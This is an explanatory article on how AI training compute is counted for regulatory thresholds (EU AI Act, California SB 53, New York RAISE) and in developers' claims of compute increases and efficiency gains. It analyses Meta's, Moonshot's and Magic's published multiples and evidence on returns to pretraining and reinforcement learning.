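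A modification can take a model past the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP while staying below the one-third threshold. Suppose a base model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company used 2 × 10^24 to modify it. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, above the systemic-risk threshold, but the modification used only 22% as much compute as the base model. The new company is therefore not a provider under the one-third test, and the original provider released a model below the systemic-risk threshold. The guidelines' rules for modifiers explicitly cover only base models that already count as systemic-risk models.

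### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes compute from the original training run and from any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, teacher models or experiments.

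The law separately defines a "frontier developer" as one that has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train such a model. A company that uses much less compute to build on a very large base model therefore seems not to be a frontier developer, even if the model's total is above the threshold.

New York's RAISE Act took a different approach to distillation in the version that lawmakers passed in 2025. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute, along with smaller models distilled from them if the smaller model's compute cost more than $5 million. The act therefore didn't need a rule for how much of the larger model's compute to count toward the smaller model's total. Amendments in 2026 brought the act much closer to California's law.

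### One model under each rule

A hypothetical company builds a model on another company's base model, which took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train. It fine-tunes the model on private data that a teacher model generated, then trains it with RL and discards three of every four rollouts.

| Activity | Compute (10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Training the base model (another company) | 9.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.2 |
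| RL, including 0.9 for discarded rollouts | 2.1 |
| Writing the private synthetic data | 1.0 |
| Training a reward model | 0.3 |
| An abandoned run | 1.5 |
| Experiments | 6.0 |
| Training the teacher (a third company) | 20.0 |

The total is 4.0 × 10^26 FLOP, half of which is the teacher. The next table shows how much of this total each rule includes. It also gives a multiple over the company's previous model, which used the same base model, the same amount of fine-tuning, a tenth as much RL and no private synthetic data. The New York row assumes that the amended act counts compute the same way as California's law.

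| Rule | What it includes | Total (10^25 FLOP) | Multiple of the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own training only | Fine-tuning and RL | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| California | Base model, fine-tuning and RL | 11.3 | 1.2 |
| New York, as amended | Base model, fine-tuning and RL | 11.3 | 1.2 |
| Epoch AI's database | Base model, fine-tuning and RL | 11.3 | 1.2 |
| European guidelines | Base model, fine-tuning, RL and private synthetic data | 12.3 | 1.3 |

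The company could truthfully announce "ten times the RL compute", but none of the multiples in the table is close to ten.

The totals under the written rules are within 10% of one another, but the legal results differ. In California, the model is a frontier model, but the company isn't a frontier developer because it used only 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP to train it. In the EU, the base model already poses systemic risk, and the company's status depends on the size of its modification. Fine-tuning, RL and synthetic data come to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 37% of the base model's training compute, so the company becomes a provider and takes on the duties for systemic-risk models.

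That result depends on what the company counts. Leaving out either the discarded rollouts or the synthetic data would bring the modification below a third. Epoch AI leaves out synthetic data, so its method would give the wrong answer under the Commission's guidelines. Epoch AI also wouldn't count this model in its projections of how many models will exceed a threshold, because it is a post-trained version of an existing one.

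### What applies in late 2026

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with these duties. The amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but not the duties for general-purpose models (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*). On 24 August, the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

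The threshold of 10^25 FLOP appears to be unchanged. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass it within months and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. The Commission can also revise its guidelines, including the list of what to count. The guidelines explain how it intends to enforce the Act but don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what "cumulative" means.

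California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

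## Choosing the baseline, and claims of equal performance for less compute

After deciding which operations count as part of a run, a developer still has to choose an earlier run to compare it with. This choice can turn an increase into a decrease. In its September 2026 post, Magic lists the 6ND compute of its own pretraining runs and of several open models. Its largest run with its current methods took 1.63 × 10^24 FLOP.

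| Baseline | Baseline's compute | Multiple for Magic's largest run |
|---|---|---|
| Magic's smaller run with the same methods | 1.58 × 10^23 FLOP | 10 |
| Magic's previous generation | 1.91 × 10^24 FLOP | 0.85 |
| Magic's generation before that | 3.85 × 10^24 FLOP | 0.42 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 2.95 × 10^24 FLOP | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.67 × 10^24 FLOP | 0.17 |

Magic wrote that it "continued scaling 10x", which is accurate for the first row. But the run used about 15% less compute than Magic's previous generation of models, and a sixth as much as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

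Developers usually compare a new model with their own previous one, partly because they know how much compute each used. Knowing both figures makes the multiple more reliable, but the multiple is also larger if the previous model was small, as may have happened when Grok 3 was compared with Grok 2. A comparison with a rival's best model is a harder test, but the developer normally has to guess how much compute the rival used.

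The best earlier model also may not be the one that used the most compute. Epoch AI points out that Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's training compute without clearly beating the best models from other companies, most of which had used less. If a developer announced ten times the compute of "the best earlier model", and that model had used as much as GPT-4, the new run would use about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3.

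### OpenAI's version numbers

Some readers infer the baseline from the version number in a model's name. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI historically used about 100 times more training compute for each whole version of GPT. Estimates for individual models roughly agree. The 6ND rule gives 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3, and Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4, or 67 times as much. At that rate, half a version should mean about a tenfold increase, and the middle estimate for GPT-4.5 is 9.5 times GPT-4's compute.

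GPT-5 doesn't fit the pattern, which would give it 100 times GPT-4's compute. Estimates range from 1.6 to 2.9 times. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at a model called GPT-5. If OpenAI had released it under that name, the increase in compute from GPT-4 to "GPT-5" would have been about tenfold, even though the training runs would have been the same.

Because the pattern has had one exception, it no longer gives a single prediction. Multiplying GPT-5's estimated compute by 100 gives between 3.3 and 6.0 × 10^27 FLOP, while starting from GPT-4 and multiplying by 100 for each of two whole versions gives 2.1 × 10^29. The second figure is about 80 times what 100,000 Blackwell GPUs could do in 120 days at half their FP8 peak, so GPT-6 Astra almost certainly didn't take that much. OpenAI chooses version numbers at release and hasn't promised that they will correspond to any amount of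 compute.

### Why multiples from different companies don't combine

One company's multiples can be multiplied together if each run is the baseline for the next and all the multiples count the same phases of training. This doesn't work between companies, because their baselines differ. If one developer announces ten times its last model's compute and another announces three times, the second may still have the larger run, because its last model may have been far larger.

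The two could be compared if both developers used the same reference run. Suppose that, counting only pretraining operations, one says its model took four times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 and the other says twice as much. The first run was then twice as large as the second. Open models make good references because outsiders can often calculate their compute. For example, *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report on that model, gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. (Magic's figure is slightly lower because it leaves out the embeddings.)

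K2 has also become a baseline for claims that a new method reaches the same performance with less compute. A shared baseline isn't enough to make these claims comparable, because the multiple also depends on how each company measures performance.

### How an equal-performance multiple works

An equal-performance multiple compares two training methods:

equal-performance multiple = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs

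Both amounts are for reaching the same level of performance. A developer could find them by training full-sized models with each method, but that would be very expensive. Instead, it usually trains a series of small models, measures how well each one predicts text that it didn't train on, and fits a curve such as

L = L₀ + a × C^(−b)

L is the loss, a measure of prediction error, and C is the training compute. L₀ is the irreducible loss, which would remain however much compute the developer used, because no model can predict text perfectly. The constants a and b come from the fit. The developer then picks a loss and reads off how much compute each method needs to reach it.

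Because b is small, a slight improvement in loss can correspond to a large saving in compute. Suppose the new method's reducible loss (the part above L₀) is always 10% lower than the old method's at the same compute. The multiple is then (1 ÷ 0.9)^(1/b). In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured an exponent b of 0.093 for their models, which would give a 3.1-fold saving. They note that the exponent for Chinchilla, measured with a different tokenizer and different data, was 0.154. With that exponent, the same 10% improvement would give only a twofold saving.

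The cleanest comparisons change one thing at a time. Nous Research's *Efficient pretraining with token superposition* (2026) compares two models of the same design, each with 10 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active. Both used the same optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), tokenizer and data, but one read and predicted neighbouring tokens in groups for the first 20–40% of training. The researchers trained both to the same loss and found that grouping tokens made training two to three times faster.

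The 6ND rule fails in this example because the model in the faster run processed several tokens as one unit early in training. That run trained on 2 trillion tokens and the ordinary one on 1.05 trillion, so the rule would give almost twice as much compute for the faster run, even though it used the same number of operations per step and finished sooner.

Another option is to hold compute fixed and compare the losses. *KITE* (2026), which proposes a way to enlarge a model partway through training, does this with the same tokenizer, data recipe and test sets. With about the same training compute, an enlarged model with 67 billion parameters reached a loss of 1.5900, compared with 1.6006 for a conventional model with 47 billion. To turn that difference of 0.0106 into a compute multiple, a reader would need to know how quickly the loss falls as compute rises.

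Equal-performance multiples can also measure savings in money. Willison (2026) reproduces a calculation by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, using OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 as the baseline. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train, on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week. Karpathy exceeded its combined score on 22 tests for about $73, using eight H100s for three hours, a 600-fold reduction in cost. Chip-hours fell about 220-fold, from 5,376 to 24, but operations fell by less because an H100 is much faster than a TPU v3. Some of the saving therefore comes from better chips rather than better training methods. The total also looks dramatic because the baseline is seven years old; the average reduction is about 2.5-fold a year.

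### Muse Spark and Kimi K3

Meta used the curve-fitting method for its claim that it could match Llama 4 Maverick with "over an order of magnitude less compute". The claim covers all of Meta's pretraining changes together, including architecture, optimisation and choice of data, so it doesn't show how much any one change contributed.

Maverick, Meta's previous model, was a convenient baseline because Meta knew exactly how it was trained, but by April 2026 it was a year old and well behind the leading models. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*, Maverick scored 18 and Muse Spark 52 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests.

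Those scores are another reason not to apply the multiple to the finished model. A model that had merely matched Maverick with a tenth of the compute would score about 18. Muse Spark scored far higher, after its own pretraining run and a lot of post-training. Meta's other launch announcement calls Muse Spark "small and fast" and describes a plan to test each generation before building a larger one, so Meta may well have used less compute for it than for Maverick. Outsiders can't check this with the 6ND rule because, as *Life After Llama* notes, Meta disclosed neither the number of parameters nor the training data.

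Meta's post also says that the new method is "significantly more efficient" than the leading base models available for comparison, but gives no number in the text. (A base model has been pretrained but not post-trained.) Magic, citing the post, puts the gain over Kimi K2 at 3.3-fold, presumably from Meta's chart. The same method is therefore more than 10 times as efficient as Maverick's and about 3.3 times as efficient as K2's. These figures can both be right, and together they imply that Meta's old method needed at least three times as much compute as Moonshot's to reach the same level on Meta's tests.

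*Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI's launch announcement for its next model, makes the smaller claim that changes to the architecture, training and data improved "overall scaling efficiency" about 2.5 times over K2. It doesn't define the term or say how Moonshot measured it.

A developer can train a new model both more efficiently and with more compute. The technical report, also called *Kimi K3* (2026), says in its abstract that K3 has 104 billion active parameters, 3.25 times as many as K2. If Moonshot trained both models on the same number of tokens, K3's pretraining took 3.25 times as much compute. If the 2.5-fold efficiency gain also holds at K3's size, matching K3 with K2's methods would take about eight times K2's compute (2.5 × 3.25). Developers sometimes call this product "effective compute". A headline could therefore give the improvement from K2 to K3 as 2.5 (efficiency), 3.25 (compute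 used) or 8 (effective compute).

Meta's figure of 3.3 and Moonshot's figure of 2.5 both use K2 as the baseline, but the companies may have used different test data, levels of performance and ways of counting compute. Given those uncertainties, the ratio of the two figures (3.3 ÷ 2.5, or about 1.3) is much too close to 1 to show that Meta's method is more efficient than Moonshot's.

### Magic's results against four open models

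Magic published more detail than either company. It measured loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, where lower is better. Measuring loss per byte rather than per token makes models with different tokenizers comparable, because tokens that cover more text are harder to predict.

Magic fitted curves to its own runs to estimate how much compute its methods would need to match each open model on each test. It then divided the open model's 6ND compute by that estimate. A value of 48, for example, means that Magic's methods would need one forty-eighth of the open model's compute.

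| Test text | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kimi K2 | Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 29 | 48 | 31 | 47 |
| Research papers, all subjects | 24 | 45 | 41 | 35 |
| Computer science papers | 62 | 120 | 108 | 69 |
| Engineering papers | 26 | 48 | 49 | 38 |
| Physics papers | 16 | 29 | 29 | 24 |
| Mathematics papers | 12 | 21 | 16 | 22 |
| Worked solutions to maths problems | 72 | 127 | 58 | 15 |

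The post's "~50x fewer FLOPs" is close to the figures for V4-Pro on code and on research papers as a whole. Magic's multiple against V4-Pro ranges from 21 on mathematics papers to 127 on worked solutions. The baseline matters just as much, since the multiple on worked solutions is only 15 against Nemotron 3 Ultra. The ">10x" in the post's title is a more cautious claim, as the lowest multiple in the table is 12.

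The table leaves out the subjects where Magic is weakest. Magic wants to build a model for coding and AI research, so it deliberately gave less weight to subjects such as local news, sport and facts about notable people. A separate chart covers 167 domains, with local news, world knowledge and law in their own panel. A multiple below 1 there means Magic's methods would need more compute than the best open model did. Any average over all 167 domains would depend on how many were about software and how many about the news.

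Some of Magic's results don't depend on a fitted curve. Its largest run had a lower loss than all four open models on all seven tests, with about a sixth of V4-Pro's compute and a quarter of Nemotron's, which supports compute multiples of at least 5.9 over V4-Pro and 4.0 over Nemotron. Its smaller run used 61 times less compute than V4-Pro. That run beat V4-Pro on computer science papers and worked solutions, tied with it on code to the three decimal places Magic reports, and did worse on the other four tests. So the claim "we match DeepSeek V4 Pro" is fair for the smaller run on code, but Magic would need roughly three times that run's compute to match V4-Pro on mathematics papers.

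### How much a small error matters

On private code, the loss fell from 0.202 bits per byte in Magic's smaller run to 0.194 in its larger one, a drop of 0.008 for 10.3 times the compute. An error of 0.002 is a quarter of that drop, so it changes the multiple by a factor of

10.3^(0.002 ÷ 0.008) ≈ 1.8

With an error of that size in either direction, a multiple of 48 could be from about 27 to 86. The curve is steeper at lower compute. Magic's smaller run had a loss 0.020 lower than a run with about a fourteenth as much compute, so an error of 0.002 there would change the multiple by a factor of only 1.3.

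The other tests are less sensitive to measurement error. The loss on worked solutions fell by 0.060 between the two largest runs, so an error of 0.002 would change the multiple for that test by about 8%. Even on code, the multiple would fall from 48 to 10 only if V4-Pro's true loss were about 0.005 lower than Magic measured. A measurement error could easily make the figure of 50 wrong, but it is less likely to explain the whole advantage.

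A bug in the software that runs an open model could cause such an error by making the model's predictions look worse than they are. Magic found problems with some software while testing the models on two types of Nvidia chip, so it compared results from two programs and asked Fireworks, a company that hosts AI models, to check the figures on its own system.

### Who chooses the test

Magic, not the open models' developers, chose the tests. The private code used in them comes from Magic's own software and from code it bought from other start-ups. Keeping this code private keeps it out of competitors' training data, but also prevents outsiders from repeating the test. Magic hadn't released its model when it published the results, so nobody else could test the model either.

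Magic took several steps to keep its tests separate from its training data. It removed any test document that shared a 96-character string with the training data or was otherwise too similar to it. It used different software to convert the test and training documents to text, since models can learn a converter's quirks. For tests of knowledge, Magic had another company's model reword or summarise the source documents, so that a model couldn't score well just by remembering the exact wording. It wrote these tests after its current training run had begun.

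Magic can't remove test documents from the open models' training data, but any overlap would help those models and lower Magic's multiples. It found one likely example in Nemotron, which predicted specific numbers and phrases from medical documents unusually well, even after the rewording. This suggests that Nemotron had memorised the originals.

These checks deal with copying better than with differences in style or date. The research papers were recent, so newer training data may cover their topics better. That could partly explain why Magic's advantage over K2, a 2025 model, is 108-fold in computer science, where topics change quickly, and only 16-fold in mathematics. Magic's emphasis on software and AI research may also explain the difference.

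The worked solutions have a different problem. Kimi K3 wrote them, and Magic kept the ones with correct answers, so a model's loss on this text depends on both how well it predicts K3's style and how well it follows the mathematics. A model pretrained on a lot of similar AI-written reasoning would do well, which may be why Nemotron does so much better than V4-Pro on this test. If so, some of the 127-fold multiple reflects familiarity with the style.

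Gundlach and colleagues left data selection out of their experiments for a related reason. Loss depends on the text used to measure it, so a change to the training data can look like a large improvement on one test and no improvement on another. They cite a comparison in which most older web datasets differed in efficiency by no more than a factor of three, although the researchers who built one newer dataset claimed a tenfold gain.

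### Gains that change with scale

Meta's claim relies on small models, and a method that works well for them may not help large ones. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a public contest in which people and AI agents try to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Some ideas from the contest do carry over, such as the Muon optimizer, which the developers of large models, including Kimi K2, have adopted. But Magic used the same contest to try out ideas and found that many changes that improved tiny models didn't improve big ones.

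Gundlach and colleagues measured how efficiency gains change with scale. They compared transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, with LSTMs, an older type of network, using models with up to 29 million parameters. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach a fairly easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the curves gave a gap of about 77 times at 2017 compute levels, and of 352 times between LSTMs and early transformers at 2023 levels. If these extensions are right, a developer who measured the gap only in small models would have greatly underestimated it at larger scales.

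That was unusual, though. When Gundlach and colleagues removed several later improvements to the transformer, the loss in efficiency was about the same at every scale they tested. They call such a multiplier "scale-invariant". They argue that any other multiplier should be given as a function of compute, because a single number is incomplete.

When efficiency gains depend on scale, the choice of baseline also affects the measured rate of progress. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that trains larger and larger mixture-of-experts models using the same methods throughout. The developer's efficiency appears to grow 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because the gap widens as compute increases, but its gain over dense transformers stays at twofold, so the measured growth rate is zero.

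Magic's table may contain a similar effect. On every test, Magic's multiple is 1.7 to 1.9 times larger against V4-Pro than against V4-Flash, which DeepSeek trained with about a quarter of V4-Pro's compute. Magic's advantage may grow with scale, or V4-Pro may have been a less efficient run than V4-Flash. Two models from one developer aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Extrapolation is less of a worry for Magic's multiples than for Meta's. Every multiple in the table corresponds to between 2.7 × 10^22 and 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for Magic's methods, well within the range of its runs. But Magic also says that matching its largest run with V4-Pro's methods would cost over $100 million. At Magic's cost per operation, that is about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, or four times V4-Pro's compute, and nobody outside DeepSeek can say how well DeepSeek's methods would work at that scale.

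*Complex KDA* (2026), a study of a component used in Kimi K3, fitted curves that accurately predicted the loss of a larger model left out of the fit. But assuming a slightly lower irreducible loss changed the fitted exponents, and the researchers warn that larger experiments could still change the exponents noticeably.

### What an efficient method may give up

A multiple also overstates the improvement if the baseline was poorly trained. Gundlach and colleagues caution that someone might find much better settings for LSTMs, which would shrink the gap they measured. This objection applies less to Magic's baselines, because they are finished models that their developers were trying to make good.

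But those developers may also have wanted models that take little compute to run. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash on about 2,400 tokens per active parameter, compared with about 20 for Chinchilla. A larger model trained on less text might have reached the same loss with less training compute. Magic gives the total compute of its own runs but not their active parameters or tokens, so outsiders can't tell how much of its advantage comes from better methods and how much from building models that take more compute to run.

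Using fewer operations also may not reduce chip time proportionately. Magic puts the cost of its largest run at about $4 million, which would buy 1.1 to 1.6 million GPU-hours at the $2.50 to $3.50 per hour that Infobae assumed for GPT-6 Astra. Spreading 1.63 × 10^24 FLOP over that many hours gives only 11–16% of a Blackwell GPU's BF16 peak, whereas DeepSeek achieved 39% of its chips' peak with V3. Magic may have paid more per hour or included other costs, in which case the percentage would be higher. But if its methods do run that slowly, its advantage in chip time is two or three times smaller than its advantage in operations.

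Multiplying the gains from separately tested changes can also overstate their combined effect. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, multiplying the individual gains predicted a total gain of 21.7 times, but making all the changes together gave only 7.9 times. Magic attributes its progress to the "multiplicative result of tens of changes", but its published multiples avoid this error because they compare complete training methods.

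### From the base model to the finished one

All of these multiples describe base models, but customers use models that have also had post-training, and a strong base model may not lead to a strong finished one. Magic was surprised to find that Nemotron 3 Ultra's base model was better than V4-Pro's "across the board", although the finished Nemotron does poorly on benchmarks, and suggested that Nvidia's post-training was weaker. Magic's published figures only partly support the claim about the base models. Nemotron has the lower loss on two of the seven tests in the table, worked solutions and computer science papers, while V4-Pro is slightly ahead on the other five. Magic may have been referring to its wider set of 167 domains.

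Even without post-training, a lower loss doesn't always mean better answers. *Complex KDA* compares the standard version of its component with a modified one. The standard version had a slightly lower loss, but neither was consistently better on tests of specific tasks. *Complex KDA* treats them as equal, given the uncertainty in the results.

Post-training can also outweigh a difference in pretraining. If reasoning methods can replace about nine tenths of pretraining compute, as Epoch AI roughly estimates, a company that needs ten times as much compute to pretrain a base model could catch up through better RL, at least on tasks that benefit from reasoning. A strong base model also doesn't guarantee equally strong results on every kind of task. Muse Spark was among the top five models on the Intelligence Index in April 2026, but The Decoder reported that it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.6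 and GPT-5.4 on a test of office-style work.

Magic did check whether its base model responds well to RL. After RL that used roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP, about 0.2% as much compute as pretraining, its largest model solved over 90% of the problems in the 2026 AIME on the first attempt, and its score was still rising. Magic then switched to 400 private problems that it says are harder, because it found signs that some other companies' models had already seen AIME questions. This is good evidence that the base model can learn to reason about mathematics without much RL. But mathematics is one of the easiest subjects for RL, because the answers are quick to check. Magic aims to build agents that work on software for long periods, and it says its next step is to scale up RL for such tasks.

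## What a compute multiple says about capability and forecasts

When a developer announces ten times the compute, many readers conclude that the new model must be much more capable. That conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- The multiple counts the compute that affects what the model can do.
- Extra pretraining compute lowers the model's loss (its prediction error) by a predictable amount.
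- A lower loss means better results on the tasks people care about.
- RL compute improves a model about as much as the same amount of pretraining compute.

Careful accounting can show that the multiple is right, but not how much the extra compute improves a model's capabilities. The evidence on that effect is much better for pretraining than for RL.

### What ten times the pretraining compute buys

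The usual starting point is the study behind Chinchilla, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). DeepMind's researchers trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the loss and E is its irreducible part. The other two terms make up the reducible loss, which comes from having a limited number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D). The published exponents are about 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β.

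For a fixed budget of 6ND, the loss is lowest when N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, puts these exponents at about 0.45 and 0.55. Ten times the compute therefore means 2.8 times the parameters and 3.5 times the tokens, and both terms shrink by the same factor:

2.8^(−0.34) ≈ 3.5^(−0.28) ≈ 0.70

Ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss, and another tenfold increase removes about 30% of what is left. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute.

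The result depends somewhat on the training text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to results on C4, a collection of web pages, and got exponents of 0.353 for both terms, which means ten times the compute cuts the reducible part of the loss by 33%. In that fit, the lowest achievable loss at 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, the budget of DeepMind's Gopher, is about 2.03, of which 1.87 is irreducible. Ten times the compute lowers the total loss to 1.97, a fall of less than 3%.

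All this assumes that the developer divides the compute well between model size and data. A developer that starts from the best division and then puts the whole increase into a larger model or more data still removes about 25% of the reducible loss. But many developers, including DeepSeek with V4-Flash, use far more data per parameter than is ideal, to get a model that is cheap to run. By the Chinchilla formula, if a model has 100 times the ideal ratio of tokens to parameters, ten times the data removes only 11% of its reducible loss, while ten times the parameters removes 42%.

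The formula is also a poor forecasting tool. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) used it to predict the loss of large runs from smaller ones, and found that the predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 was trained with about 900 times Chinchilla's compute, so the 30% figure is a rough guide at best for current models.

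### From loss to test scores

Even an exact figure for loss wouldn't tell us how much a benchmark score will improve. Loss is an average over a huge amount of text, most of which has nothing to do with any particular test. Test scores also respond unevenly to improvements in a model. Suppose a model has to get 20 steps right to solve a problem. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it solves 12% of such problems. At 95% it solves 36%, and at 99% it solves 82%. A small improvement per step can therefore raise the score on one test sharply while barely changing the score on an easier one.

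Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Comparing different sizes of model within one family shows the effect of pretraining compute on this score most clearly, because the developer trained them by similar methods on about the same amount of text. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scores 15 points more than the 7-billion version, for ten times the compute. In the Llama 3.1 family, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters adds 10 points for about nine times the compute, and going from 70 to 405 billion adds 3.5 points for about six times. The scores are uncertain (the 90% range for the smallest Llama 2 model is 89 to 105), but these comparisons do not give a single number of points for a tenfold increase in compute.

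A model with a higher overall score can still be worse at some tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI called its largest training run so far, led the overall index in September 2026 with 166 and set a record in mathematics. On software engineering, it scored 164, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

### Ord's estimate of the returns to RL

For RL, the most discussed estimate comes from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. They plot o1's AIME score against RL compute and against inference compute (how long the model thinks before answering), each over a hundredfold increase. Ord points out that 100 times the inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times the RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The slope for RL is half as steep, so a rise from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times the RL compute. OpenAI's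 later chart for o1 and o3 fits this, with a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

Ord also found that o3 reaches the same scores as o1 with about a third of the tokens, which suggests that ten times the RL compute improves scores about as much as letting the model think three times as long. GPT-5 has a similar advantage over o3 on tests of software and science. Another tenfold increase in RL compute could explain this, but OpenAI hasn't reported one, and other changes to the model could also be the cause.

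Ord argues that most of the benefit of RL comes from longer reasoning. A reasoning model gives somewhat better answers than its base model at the same length, but RL also teaches it to make good use of much longer chains of thought. To separate the two effects, Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the model he assumes it was built on. He measured how far the older model fell below the newer one's trend at the same number of tokens. He credited that gap to better reasoning and the rest of the gain to longer answers, which were up to about 30 times as long on one of the tests.

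| Test | Total gain (percentage points) | From better reasoning at the same length | From longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 34 | 6 | 28 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 24 | 9 | 15 |
| Mock AIME | 49 | 4 | 45 |

A developer pays for training once but for reasoning every time someone uses the model. If a score depends on 30 times as many reasoning tokens, a training multiple leaves out much of what produced it. RL may still have contributed a lot, because the older model might have gained nothing from 30 times as many tokens, since it hadn't learned to use them.

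Ord then compares RL with pretraining. Two earlier estimates suggest that 100 times the training compute improves a model about as much as 1,000 times the inference compute. Combined with the o1 charts, they imply that matching the gain from 100 times the pretraining compute would take about a million times the RL compute. Ord calculates that a millionfold increase from Grok 4, which used roughly equal amounts of pretraining and RL compute, would take five years of the world's electricity production. He expects one or two more affordable tenfold increases in RL compute, and after that mostly gains from longer reasoning.

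### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL gains come largely with longer reasoning, but advises treating the 10,000-fold figure "with a grain of salt". The slopes come from a few points on charts whose axes originally had no numbers. (Ord found a later version with a relative scale, which confirms the hundredfold span.) Outsiders also don't know training details that could affect the slope.

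The more important objection is that RL has probably become more efficient. When RL was a tiny part of the cost of training, OpenAI had little reason to make it efficient. Developers have since improved their methods and built better and more varied tasks. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which a newer method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1. If OpenAI's slope doubled, the rise from 20% to 80% would take 100 times the RL compute rather than 10,000 times. The experiment used far less compute than o1 or o3, so Epoch AI doesn't treat it as directly comparable.

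Epoch AI also expects the cost of long reasoning to fall. OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million tokens for the same score. Its price per token was higher, so the cost fell about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the overall trend is a five- to tenfold fall each year, but warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to look better on benchmarks than they are.

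So Ord's figure is best read as an estimate for OpenAI's methods in 2024 and early 2025, on one kind of mathematics problem. Epoch AI gives good reasons to expect better returns now, but gives no measurement of those returns at the scale of current models.

### A fitted curve for RL

The experiment that Epoch AI cites is the largest published study of the question. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They kept back 1,000 of about 53,000 problems. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each of these 1,000 problems 16 times, and the researchers fitted a curve to the share it got right:

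R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (Cmid ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the score at the start, and A is the ceiling the method would approach with unlimited compute. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the score rises. In one set of experiments, the researchers estimated B at about 2 for their best method. The table shows how ten times the RL compute changes the score when B is 2.

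| Increase in RL compute | Share of the possible gain before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.1 × Cmid to Cmid | 1% | 50% |
| From Cmid to 10 × Cmid | 50% | 99% |
| From 10 × Cmid to 100 × Cmid | 99% | 99.99% |

A developer could announce each of these increases as "ten times the RL compute", but the last would barely improve the model unless the developer also raised the ceiling. More compute for the same run can't raise the ceiling, but other changes can. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, the estimated ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write longer answers slowed its early progress but also raised the ceiling. A larger mixture-of-experts model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth of the RL compute.

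The curve is far steeper than Ord's estimate. With B at 2, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes only four times the compute. But the two results are too different in kind for either to refute the other. Khatri and colleagues tested their model on the same kind of problem it trained on, and measured its progress towards a ceiling of about 61% for their best method. Ord measured progress on a separate competition, across several versions of much larger models.

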